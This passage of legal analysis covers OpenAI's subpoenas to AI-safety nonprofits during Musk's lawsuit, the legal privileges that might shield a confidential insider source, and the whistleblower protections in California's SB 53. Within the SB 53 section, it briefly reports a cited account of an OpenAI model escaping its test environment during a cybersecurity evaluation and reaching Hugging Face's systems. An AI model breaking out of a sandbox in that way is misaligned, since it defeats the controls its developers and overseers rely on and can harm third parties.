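Encode's brief gave OpenAI a more specific reason for suspicion. Kwon wrote that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded these groups and whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder. Kwon also said that The Midas Project had formed "suddenly" and campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. In October 2025 Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, which puts its founding around March 2024, about a month after Musk first sued OpenAI in state court. Kwon had a point about the timing, but it is weak evidence of secret funding, because a watchdog could have had many reasons to start watching OpenAI in 2024.

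Page accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to information from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as its requests were well founded and narrowly tailored. Page thought the requests were neither. Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and all the groups Page discussed had publicly criticized Musk. According to Bell, the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

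Kwon argued that a group that inserts itself into a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. Page answered that nonprofits often file amicus briefs and that companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief in the case. Encode's brief matters little to whether OpenAI could subpoena it, because a litigant can subpoena any nonparty that holds relevant evidence. But the brief did give OpenAI a better reason to subpoena Encode than it had to subpoena groups that had stayed out of the lawsuit.

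James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that the funding theory was relevant enough to justify the demands, because the links to Musk were so speculative. He told Field that such requests might be appropriate between giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at small nonprofits, which would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those bills.

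Outsiders disagreed about how unusual this was. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way and called the tactics "scorched-earth". Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that term "extremely hyperbolic". Lee also suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, rather than setting out to harass its critics. This is plausible, but Kwon defended the requests, which makes them harder to treat as a mistake by outside counsel.

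Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X about the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company but argued that it could fight him with what was already public. He compared the episode to OpenAI's 2024 crisis over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticizing it, and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam wrote in a personal capacity and under his own name about subpoenas that were already public, so he had no source or company secret to protect.

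On this evidence, OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk's money but asked for far more than it needed to answer it. It is harder to judge from the documents whether OpenAI also meant to intimidate the groups, as Calvin believes. The timing adds to the suspicion, since Calvin received his subpoena while legislators were still debating SB 53, and Johnston's came shortly before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring. But litigation deadlines could also explain the timing.

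### What the groups handed over

Encode replied to the subpoena that Musk did not fund it and that it would produce no documents, and OpenAI never responded, according to Calvin in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). This is compatible with Kwon's account, which was that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and declined to provide the rest, that discovery had closed, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Once Encode had objected, it was up to OpenAI to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Kwon announced the close of discovery eight days after the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena, so a lack of time may be one reason OpenAI did not press harder.

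Johnston found a lawyer and talked with other recipients. He learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. Field reported that Johnston had so far avoided providing "the full extent" of the documents, so he may have provided some of them. There is no comparable public account of what the other groups produced.

No source is known to have been unmasked, but this is only partly reassuring. OpenAI would have no reason to announce that it had recognized a source in someone's files, and the source might not want to draw attention to it either.

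Two judges had meanwhile begun to lose patience with the litigation. In July Judge Gonzalez Rogers struck out 16 of OpenAI's defenses. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) describes her order as critical of both sides. In August a magistrate judge who had earlier let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's efforts to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering that decision, having seen how much discovery OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening".

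thezvi treats that remark as a rebuke over the demands on nonprofits. The dispute before the judge seems to have been narrower. Musk's lawyers were objecting to OpenAI's demands for evidence about the bid, which OpenAI's lawyers called targeted, according to Malay Mail. By August 29 a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on the bid and on any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg, saying that it must wait, as Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported. The ruling still helped the nonprofits, because request 9 was about bids and requests 2 and 3 asked about Meta. It did not deal with request 6 or 7. No judge appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' own subpoenas, so the episode set no precedent on whether a company may demand everything a critic holds about its governance.

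The subpoenas were costly even for groups that did not comply. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterward, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This also affects future sources, because a group without legal insurance will find it harder to fight the next subpoena.

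The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring in October 2025 and attached oversight conditions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. OpenAI completed the restructuring the same month.

### The trial

The insiders whom discovery visibly reached in this case were senior and already publicly known. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, to give Musk's side a memo by Brockman and to sit for a second deposition about his own stake in the company, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). The public knew the memo only as "self-deleting", but Musk's lawyers learned that it still existed when they questioned Sutskever. An insider who relies on disappearing messages runs the same risk, because a copy may survive and a witness may have to admit it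 under oath.

The trial began on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified by video deposition that Altman had sown distrust among senior executives. On May 18 an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk planned to appeal, according to AI Law Wiki. ChatGPT Is Eating the World notes that the time limits for suing were two and three years.

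The result depended on when Musk sued, so the funding of OpenAI's critics did not affect it. OpenAI could not have known that in August 2025, and litigants have to prepare for arguments that a court may never reach. Still, any source the subpoenas exposed would have lost their confidentiality over an issue that did not decide the case.

### Twelve former employees who gave their names

Some insiders had already spoken openly in the same lawsuit. On April 11, 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. The brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One signer, Todor Markov, who had since joined Anthropic, added a sworn declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" and saying he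 had lied to employees about the agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing the company.

OpenAI could read these twelve people's names in the court file, so a subpoena could not unmask them. They accepted other risks. Markov told Goldman that a large share of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help the court resolve the legal issues before it at that stage. She had earlier accepted Encode's brief, which addressed whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. The refusal suggests that an amicus brief is a limited way for insiders to speak openly. They mostly have facts to offer, and courts want facts from witnesses, whom the other side can question. A former employee who wants a court to rely on what they saw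 may therefore have to testify under oath and answer questions from OpenAI's lawyers, including about who else they have told.

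## Privileges that can keep a source's name out of court

No American privilege specifically protects people who confide in an advocacy group, so the group in the example would have to protect the engineer with a privilege that courts developed for some other relationship. Freedom of association and the reporter's privilege are the closest fits, but a judge can override either one if the company needs the evidence badly enough. The attorney-client privilege is harder to overcome, but it covers only conversations with a lawyer.

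### Freedom of association

The First Amendment protects people's right to join together to promote their views, and exposing them can interfere with that right. As the Supreme Court recounted in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), Alabama's attorney general sued in the 1950s to ban the NAACP from the state. He demanded the names and addresses of all its Alabama members, and a state court fined the organization $100,000 for refusing. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). It reasoned that exposure would lead members to quit and deter others from joining, and that the attorney general had no interest strong enough to justify the demand.

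The Court applied the same principle to donors in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California's attorney general wanted the names and addresses of everyone who gave more than $5,000 in a year to either of two charities. He promised not to publish the names, but the Court held that the demand violated the First Amendment because he had not tailored it closely enough to his needs.

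In both cases a public official wanted the names. The advocacy group faces a private company, so it needs a court that will apply the principle to an ordinary civil subpoena, as the Ninth Circuit does. The Ninth Circuit's leading case arose from Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that limited marriage in California to a man and a woman. Two same-sex couples challenged the measure and asked its official sponsors for their communications about it, including internal messages about campaign strategy. The trial judge ordered the sponsors to produce 21 documents. Judge Fisher (2010), in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, overturned that ruling and noted that the privilege applies "even if all of the litigants are private entities". He was quoting a 1987 decision of the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, where The Midas Project's founder lives.

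Perry set out a two-step test. The group must first show that disclosure could plausibly discourage people from associating with it or speaking freely within it. Sworn statements about how people would react can be enough. In Perry, one of the measure's sponsors said that disclosure would "drastically alter" how he communicated and might stop him from sponsoring another measure. The burden then shifts to the party seeking the documents to show that they are highly relevant, a stricter standard than ordinary relevance in discovery. That party must also show that it has tailored its request carefully and cannot get the information elsewhere. The judge weighs the party's need for the documents against the harm of disclosure.

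The company would struggle at the second step, because payment records could show whether the investor funded the group. The group would struggle at the first, because Fisher limited the holding to private messages among the "core group" of people who work out a campaign's strategy and message. An engineer who only describes what happened to a safety test falls outside that core group. The group has a better claim if the engineer also helped decide what the campaign would say, but proving that would mean describing the engineer's role, which would give the company another clue to the engineer's identity.

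Perry lets a judge order a campaign to produce messages outside the privilege, such as appeals to potential supporters, with the names redacted. Redacting the names would do little to hide the engineer's identity.

In the second *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* ruling (2010), three months after the first, the same Ninth Circuit judges considered subpoenas to groups that had opposed Proposition 8 but were not parties to the lawsuit. The trial judge had written that the privilege did not cover communications between separate organizations. The Ninth Circuit judges called that interpretation "questionable" if it meant that a core group could never span several organizations. But they refused to intervene, partly because the groups had not given the lower court enough information to determine who belonged to a core group. They added that a nonparty would have to disobey the order and be held in contempt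 of court before it could appeal. The ACLU of Northern California, one of the groups, called the ruling an important victory and said it would turn over documents.

A recent case in Idaho went better for the nonparty. Two advocacy organizations and an individual were challenging a state law that makes it a crime to help a minor obtain an abortion while hiding it from her parents. In September 2025 they subpoenaed Right to Life of Idaho, an anti-abortion group, and later narrowed their demand to its dealings with state legislators. The group moved to quash, but the judge found its sworn statement too general and told it to log any documents it withheld. In *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus*, its lawyers, Bopp and Maughon (2026), argued that the court in Perry had accepted a less specific statement. The Ninth Circuit declined to step in (*In re Right to Life of Idaho*, 2026).

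The group then filed a log and a more detailed statement of the expected harm. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Debora Grasham of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quashed the subpoena (*Matsumoto v. Labrador*, 2026). She found the messages highly relevant to the claim that the law interfered with travel between states. But she said the plaintiffs should first try something less intrusive, such as a public records request, and that inefficiency, cost and timing did not excuse them from trying. They may return to court if that fails. According to *Federal Court Halts Attempt to Compel National Right to Life's Internal Advocacy Communications* (Bopp, 2026), a federal court in Washington, D.C., also quashed a parallel subpoena to the National Right to Life Committee. The plaintiffs have appealed that decision.

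Grasham's order helps the advocacy group because it protected messages that had gone to legislators, who were outsiders, and she did not discuss whether they belonged to Right to Life of Idaho's core. By analogy, the advocacy group could argue that other insiders would stop confiding in it if it had to hand over the engineer's messages, and that the company should ask for payment records first. But other judges need not follow a magistrate judge's order. Right to Life of Idaho also supported its claim with a log of who had exchanged messages with whom, and an advocacy group with a confidential source cannot safely give the company such a log.

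### Whether First Choice helps against a private company

The Supreme Court decided First Choice unanimously on April 29, 2026. First Choice is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women in New Jersey and does not provide abortions. The state's attorney general subpoenaed it for 28 categories of documents, including some that would reveal donors' names, phone numbers and employers. Lower federal courts held that First Choice could not yet sue, because no state court had ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an official demand for donors' names immediately discourages people from associating with a group.

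The decision does not directly apply to private litigants. It settled only whether First Choice could bring its case in federal court, not whether the subpoena was constitutional. First Choice had sued under a federal statute that allows claims against people who act under state authority, and a company's lawyers ordinarily do not act under that authority. The group in the example doesn't need a separate lawsuit. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the recipient of a subpoena could already raise the First Amendment in a motion to quash.

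Techdirt's *With First Choice Women’s Centers V. Davenport* (2026) welcomed the ruling as further protection for anonymous speech. The Court's reasoning could help the advocacy group if the company offers an attorneys' eyes only order, as it probably will. New Jersey made a similar offer to keep the donors' names confidential, and the Court held that this would not cure the harm. The Court asked whether Alabama could have won its case by promising to keep the NAACP's membership list to itself. Under Perry, by contrast, a protective order can count against a claim of harm, although it is not decisive. A judge might still distinguish the company's offer from New Jersey's, because an attorney general can bring charges against a group's supporters and a company cannot.

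In October 2026 federal judge Joseph Goodwin went further against another official, barring West Virginia's attorney general for 14 days from enforcing subpoenas to two environmental groups. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) reproduces the order. The attorney general had asked for ten years of files, including unpublished drafts, internal arguments and the coalitions the groups had joined. Goodwin objected that this was a demand to know how the groups had reached their views and "who stood with them". OpenAI's request for everything its critics held on its governance would have covered much of the same kind of material. But Goodwin's reasoning concerned a state's power to investigate, and the attorney general could not identify a single consumer the groups had cheated. A company defending a lawsuit has a more ordinary reason to want documents.

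### The reporter's privilege, and whether a watchdog qualifies

The reporter's privilege protects people who gather information for publication. In federal court it comes from judges' interpretations of the First Amendment, not from a statute, and its strength varies across the country.

The Ninth Circuit's leading decisions on the journalist's privilege came from a defamation suit that two sons brought against their father, Leonard Shoen, over statements linking them to their sister-in-law's murder. The sons subpoenaed the notes and tapes of Ronald Watkins, who had interviewed their father for a book. In Shoen v. Shoen (1993), the court held that a book author can claim the privilege. The test was whether the person had intended from the start to gather information for the public, regardless of whether they worked for a newspaper.

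A second Shoen decision, in 1995, set the standard for getting a nonparty journalist's material when the source is not confidential. The litigant must have exhausted all reasonable alternatives, and the material must be clearly relevant to an important issue and not duplicate other evidence. The sons had not met that standard, so Watkins kept his material even though everyone knew that Leonard Shoen was his source. A confidential source like the engineer has a stronger case for protection.

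A watchdog that publishes reports could qualify under this approach. The Midas Project interviewed former employees and then published "The OpenAI Files", which is much closer to what Watkins did than to lobbying. It would need to show that it interviewed them in order to publish what it learned. Encode would have a harder time claiming the privilege for messages with former employees about SB 53, because it was trying to pass a bill. Many groups do both kinds of work, sometimes in the same email thread, so a judge may have to sort the messages by purpose. An early message telling the engineer that the group is writing a report would help show that it intended to publish.

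The group must also show that it works independently. In Chevron Corp. v. Berlinger (2011), the federal appeals court in New York held that Joe Berlinger, who had made a documentary about a pollution lawsuit against Chevron, had not shown enough independence to keep his unused footage from Chevron. The plaintiffs' lawyer had asked him to tell the story from their side. If the investor in the example paid for the group's campaign and helped shape it, the company could use this to attack the privilege. A group that can show where its money comes from is better placed to protect its sources.

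Even a professional reporter can lose a claim of privilege. Catherine Herridge, the journalist fined for protecting a source, had reported on a scientist who later sued the government over leaks about her. The courts ordered Herridge to name the source because the scientist could not prove her case without the name and had already looked for it elsewhere. The engineer is in a stronger position because the company can defend itself against the investor without knowing who described the safety tests.

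### California's shield law and the Apple leaks

Some states protect reporters through statutes called shield laws. California's, which is also in the state constitution, covers publishers, editors, reporters and others connected with a newspaper, magazine or "other periodical publication". A court cannot hold them in contempt for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished information. Contempt is the main threat against a nonparty that refuses to comply, so the law gives nonparty journalists nearly complete protection in civil cases.

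After two websites published Apple's secret plans for a device to record live sound on its computers, Apple sued the unknown people who had leaked them. It obtained permission to subpoena the sites' publishers and also sought messages from one site's email provider. Apple (2005) argued that the publishers were not among the limited class of "newspersons" the shield law protects, and that spreading trade secrets was not legitimate newsgathering.

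In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (Rushing, 2006), a California appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that the shield law covered the websites and that the publishers also had a constitutional privilege, which a judge could set aside only after weighing five factors. The European Audiovisual Observatory traces these factors to a 1984 California case, *Mitchell v. Superior Court*. They are whether the journalist is a party, whether the information is central to the claim, whether the litigant has tried other sources, how important confidentiality is and, in a libel case, whether the plaintiff can show that the statement was false. Apple had interviewed employees who might have leaked the plans, but it had not questioned them under oath.

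O'Grady resembles the AI cases more closely than the Shoen decisions do, because Apple was looking for insiders. The publishers won even though Apple needed the leakers' names to pursue its claim, whereas the company in the example has no claim against the engineer. However, the websites in O'Grady published news regularly. A watchdog that publishes investigations every month and corrects its errors has a good argument that it runs a periodical publication, but the argument is weaker for a watchdog that releases a single long report as part of a campaign, even if the report is excellent journalism.

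The court also held that the company could not get the messages from the group's email provider instead, because the federal Stored Communications Act forbids it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Subpoenas to Service Providers for Contents of Stored E-Mail* explains that in a civil case the provider may not hand over the contents unless the subscriber consents. The act gives less protection to account records, such as a subscriber's name, and it does not let the group withhold copies in its own inbox.

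### Why a federal court may not apply a state's shield law

The shield law might not apply if the investor sues in federal court, even in San Francisco. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal law governs privilege in cases about federal rights, and state law governs it only for the parts of a civil case that rest on state law. State legislatures therefore can't decide what evidence is available to enforce a federal statute, and the same privileges apply to a state-law claim in either court system.

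Many lawsuits combine federal and state claims. When the same documents bear on both, the Ninth Circuit generally applies federal privilege law to all the claims, because keeping a message secret for one claim is pointless if it must be disclosed for another. Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI included federal racketeering claims and state-law claims. A nonprofit relying on California's shield law in that case would first have had to argue that the documents OpenAI wanted were relevant only to the state claims. Musk's earlier lawsuit was in California state court, where the shield law would have applied without that argument.

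A group that loses this argument can still claim the federal reporter's privilege, but that privilege depends on a balancing test instead of giving nearly complete protection. The plaintiff's choice of court therefore matters to the source, who has no say in it. The engineer may message the group a year before anyone sues, when nobody can know which law will govern the messages.

Protections under the US Constitution do not depend on this choice. Freedom of association applies in both state and federal courts, although judges in different places may apply it differently.

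### Anonymous speech

The First Amendment also protects people who speak anonymously. The speaker may claim this protection, usually by filing a motion under a pseudonym to quash a subpoena to the website that carried the speech. The test the court applies depends on whether the litigant wants to sue the speaker or only to get the speaker's evidence.

In Krinsky v. Doe 6 (2008), an executive of a Florida company sued ten anonymous people over insulting messages about her on a Yahoo finance board. She subpoenaed Yahoo for their identities, and one of them objected. A California appeals court held that she must first produce enough evidence to support a libel claim. It found that the objector's messages were crude insults rather than factual accusations, and blocked the subpoena.

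ZL Technologies v. Does 1-7 (2017) shows how the same approach can fail to protect an insider. Seven self-described current or former employees had criticized the software company ZL on Glassdoor, a website for anonymous reviews of employers. ZL sued them for libel and asked the court to make Glassdoor identify them. The trial court refused, but a California appeals court reversed, because some reviews made factual claims about how managers ran the company and ZL had offered evidence that these were false. The more specific a reviewer's criticism is, the more easily a company can meet this test. For example, a court can find it true or false that managers cut a month of testing to a week, while "Management is clueless" is an opinion.

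The company in the example isn't suing the engineer, so Doe v. 2TheMart.com (2001) is more relevant. Shareholders had accused 2TheMart, an internet company, of fraud. It subpoenaed the host of an online message board to identify 23 people who had criticized it there, because it wanted to argue that their messages, not its own conduct, had made its share price fall. A federal judge in Seattle required the company to show four things:

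- that it had issued the subpoena in good faith;
- that the information related to a core claim or defense;
- that the speakers' identities were directly and materially relevant to that claim or defense;
- that it could not get sufficient information from any other source.

The judge quashed the subpoena. 2TheMart could compare the public messages with its share price without knowing who had written them.

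The engineer would do well under this test, because the engineer's name adds nothing to a dispute about funding. Persuading a judge to use the test would be harder. 2TheMart wanted the names of critics who had posted publicly under pseudonyms, whereas the company here wants private messages that the engineer sent to people who know the engineer's name. The group could reply that its campaign report published the engineer's words anonymously, so the messages would unmask an anonymous speaker. That is a reasonable argument, but none of these three cases involved private messages to an intermediary.

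The Ninth Circuit has not settled on one test either. In a 2011 case about anonymous online speakers, it said the protection should depend on the nature of the speech, with political speech receiving more than commercial speech. Criticism of an AI company's safety practices could count as speech on a public issue, although the company may describe it as a leak by a disgruntled former employee.

### The government's informer privilege

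The informer's privilege belongs to the government, not to the whistleblower. In Roviaro v. United States (1957), the Supreme Court described it as the government's right to withhold the names of people who report violations of law to the officials who enforce it. The Court weighed the public's interest in encouraging such reports against the defendant's need to prepare a defense. It reversed the conviction because the government had withheld the name of an informer who was the only other participant in the defendant's heroin deal and might have been an important witness.

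The government can also use the privilege in civil cases. In In re Perez (2014), the Labor Department was suing an employer over pay, and a trial court ordered it to identify employees who had given it information. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order before trial.

A private group cannot claim the privilege, even if it helps people report wrongdoing and promises them confidentiality. If the engineer sends the same account of the safety tests to the advocacy group and a federal agency, the agency may be able to withhold its copy, but the group must find another reason to withhold its own. The agency may also have trouble withholding its copy if the company was not breaking any law, because the Court defined the privilege as covering reports of violations.

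The group's copy could also undo the agency's protection. Under the Roviaro decision, the privilege ends once the informer's identity is known to "those who would have cause to resent the communication". The agency may therefore lose the privilege if the company learns the engineer's name from the group's messages. An insider who reports to the government and also talks to an advocacy group depends on the weaker of the two protections.

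### What the attorney-client privilege does not cover

A client's confidential communications with a lawyer are privileged if the client is seeking legal advice. The client holds the privilege, and the lawyer must normally assert it on the client's behalf. Unlike the protections that depend on a balancing test, this privilege cannot be overridden merely because the other side badly needs the information.

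Attorney-client privilege usually does not cover the client's name, because courts treat the fact that someone hired a lawyer as separate from what they discussed. Baird v. Koerner (1960) is the best-known exception. Baird, a tax lawyer, sent the government a check for unpaid taxes on behalf of clients he refused to identify. The Ninth Circuit held that he could keep their names secret because naming them would in effect have revealed why they had sought his advice. Courts have since read the exception narrowly, but an insider who asks a lawyer to make an anonymous report closely resembles Baird's clients.

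The engineer's messages to the advocacy group fall outside attorney-client privilege because the group is not the engineer's lawyer. Having someone with a law degree on the group's staff makes little difference. Nathan Calvin, for example, was Encode's general counsel, so his client was Encode. A former employee who asked Calvin for personal legal advice might have had a claim to privilege, but one who discussed a bill with him would not. The group can protect its own requests for legal advice about the subpoena, but those are separate from the engineer's messages.

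An insider can also lose the privilege by sharing the advice. If the engineer asks a lawyer what the confidentiality agreement permits and forwards the answer to the group, the company can argue that the answer is no longer confidential. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts either. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), a drug company's lawyers asked its managers about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the government wanted the managers' answers. The Supreme Court protected those answers but said the government could still ask the managers what they knew. If the engineer has to testify, the engineer can't refuse to describe the meeting about safety tests just because the engineer also told a lawyer about it.

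Upjohn also matters to insiders who raise concerns within a company. When an employee answers questions from the company's lawyers, the privilege normally belongs to the company, so the company can waive it and reveal what the employee said, even if the employee objects.

A lawyer can still protect a source by acting as a go-between. If the engineer tells only a lawyer, and the lawyer passes on the facts without the name, the group has no name to produce. The facts are no longer secret, because the engineer meant the group to have them, and they may let the company guess who the source was. But the company would have to get the name from the lawyer, who has a much stronger right to refuse than the group does.

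| Protection | Who may claim it | What the court asks | Would it cover the engineer's messages to the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of association | The group or its members | Could disclosure discourage association? If so, are the documents highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere? | Possibly, but Perry's limit to a core group may exclude a source |
| Reporter's privilege | Someone who gathers information for publication | Has the litigant exhausted other sources, and how important is the information? California's shield law is stricter but may not apply in federal court | Probably, if the group gathered the messages for a report and works independently |
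| Anonymous speech | The speaker, often under a pseudonym | For a nonparty speaker, does the speaker's identity matter to a core claim, and is there no other source? | Uncertain, because the messages were private and the group knows the name |
| Informer privilege | The government | Does the need for the name outweigh the public interest in protecting people who report violations? | No, although an agency may protect its own copy |
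| Attorney-client privilege | The client, usually through the lawyer | Was this a confidential communication to obtain legal advice? | No, unless the engineer was seeking legal advice from the group's lawyer |

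## What AI whistleblower laws protect, and whether they reach a subpoena

The engineer who told an advocacy group about the shortened safety tests has little protection under American whistleblower law, because the statutes most relevant to AI workers cover reports to the government or within the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows that pattern and does not address subpoenas. European law can protect someone who goes public through a civil society group, but it also allows courts to order disclosure of a whistleblower's name.

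Insiders who report to the right office may still be exposed by a subpoena. AI whistleblower laws mainly punish retaliation, and a company can argue that serving a subpoena is ordinary litigation, which other legal doctrines protect even when the motive is hostile.

### Who can report under SB 53, and about what

Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is about transparency. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A separate chapter, added to the state's Labor Code, protects whistleblowers.

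SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI was the only large one, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list has very likely grown since.

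Within those companies, the chapter protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) that causes injury or property loss. The Institute notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the staff assigned to catastrophic risk. The chapter leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to probe models for weaknesses. Earlier versions of the bill included contractors, but amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

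A covered employee can report a danger to public health or safety if it is "specific and substantial" and stems from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. But the threshold for catastrophic risk is high, because the company's activities must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

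Many worrying problems fall below that threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this could have pointed to a model evading control, but would also have needed reasonable cause to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labor law blog OnLabor, gives the example of chatbots that contribute to users' psychotic episodes. These chatbots endanger public health but probably don't meet SB 53's definition.

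SB 53 also protects covered employees who report violations of its transparency rules, and this may prove the more useful protection. A large developer that does not follow its own published framework breaks state law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company in the example is a large developer whose framework promised a month of testing, cutting the tests to a week may now be illegal, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a promise. For large developers, California therefore provides some of the protection Luskin wanted from the federal bill for people who report breaches of a company's own safety protocols.

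The company writes the framework, which weakens this protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warned that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring a framework and separately protecting reports of catastrophic danger. But employees have much less to report if the company promises "appropriate testing" in its framework than if it promises four weeks of testing.

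### Where a covered employee can go, and what the company may not do

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The law does not protect reports to journalists or advocacy groups, even when the danger is imminent.

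A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. The inclusion of contracts matters because OpenAI, according to Gantt, once made Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on an agreement not to disparage the company. But the ban protects only reports to the listed recipients, so it does not stop the company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against the engineer for talking to an advocacy group.

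Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report what it is doing about the concern. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

The Institute notes that companies can probably work out who made an anonymous report through this channel, especially if they open it only to covered employees, and that nothing expressly bars them from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore be identified and punished without having a claim under SB 53.

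If a retaliation case reaches court, the employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge who has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law can issue an injunction (an order to stop or undo the retaliation). When deciding on temporary relief, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

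The fines for retaliation are small. The Institute puts them at up to $10,000 per violation under California's Labor Code, an amount that a large developer earning $500 million a year makes in about 11 minutes. The $1 million maximum applies to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation. Damages in a lawsuit could cost the developer considerably more.

### What happens to a report after the state receives it

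SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports that omits anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Section 1102.7, which governs the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, requires the office to keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review.

These rules leave gaps. The attorney general can forward an individual report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The employee's identity is not on that list, though it is on the corresponding list for the annual summary. An exemption from public records requests also does not by itself create a privilege in a lawsuit, so an agency that receives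 a subpoena for the report would need another basis for withholding it, such as the informer privilege.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in all industries, including AI company staff who are not covered employees under SB 53. It covers reports of suspected violations of any federal, state or local law. According to the text published by FindLaw, employees may report to government and law enforcement agencies, people with authority over them, colleagues who can investigate or correct the violation, and public bodies holding an investigation or hearing.

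Each law covers something the other doesn't. A product engineer with no safety duties can't use SB 53's chapter to report a catastrophic danger, but can use section 1102.5 to tell the government that the company has ignored its published framework. Section 1102.5 mentions only rules, regulations and policies that would stop an employee from reporting, while SB 53 also forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5.

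Section 1102.5 is better suited to unmasking in one respect, because it protects both employees who made a report and those who the employer "believes" have made or may make one. If a company concludes from clues in a privilege log that an employee reported it to the attorney general and fires that person, the firing can be illegal even if the company picked the wrong employee. The section also bars retaliation against an employee whose relative made a report, which matters in a region where couples often work in the same industry.

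It has one large exception, which still lets employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company may well call its test methods and results trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such exception, so a covered employee would do better to rely on that chapter.

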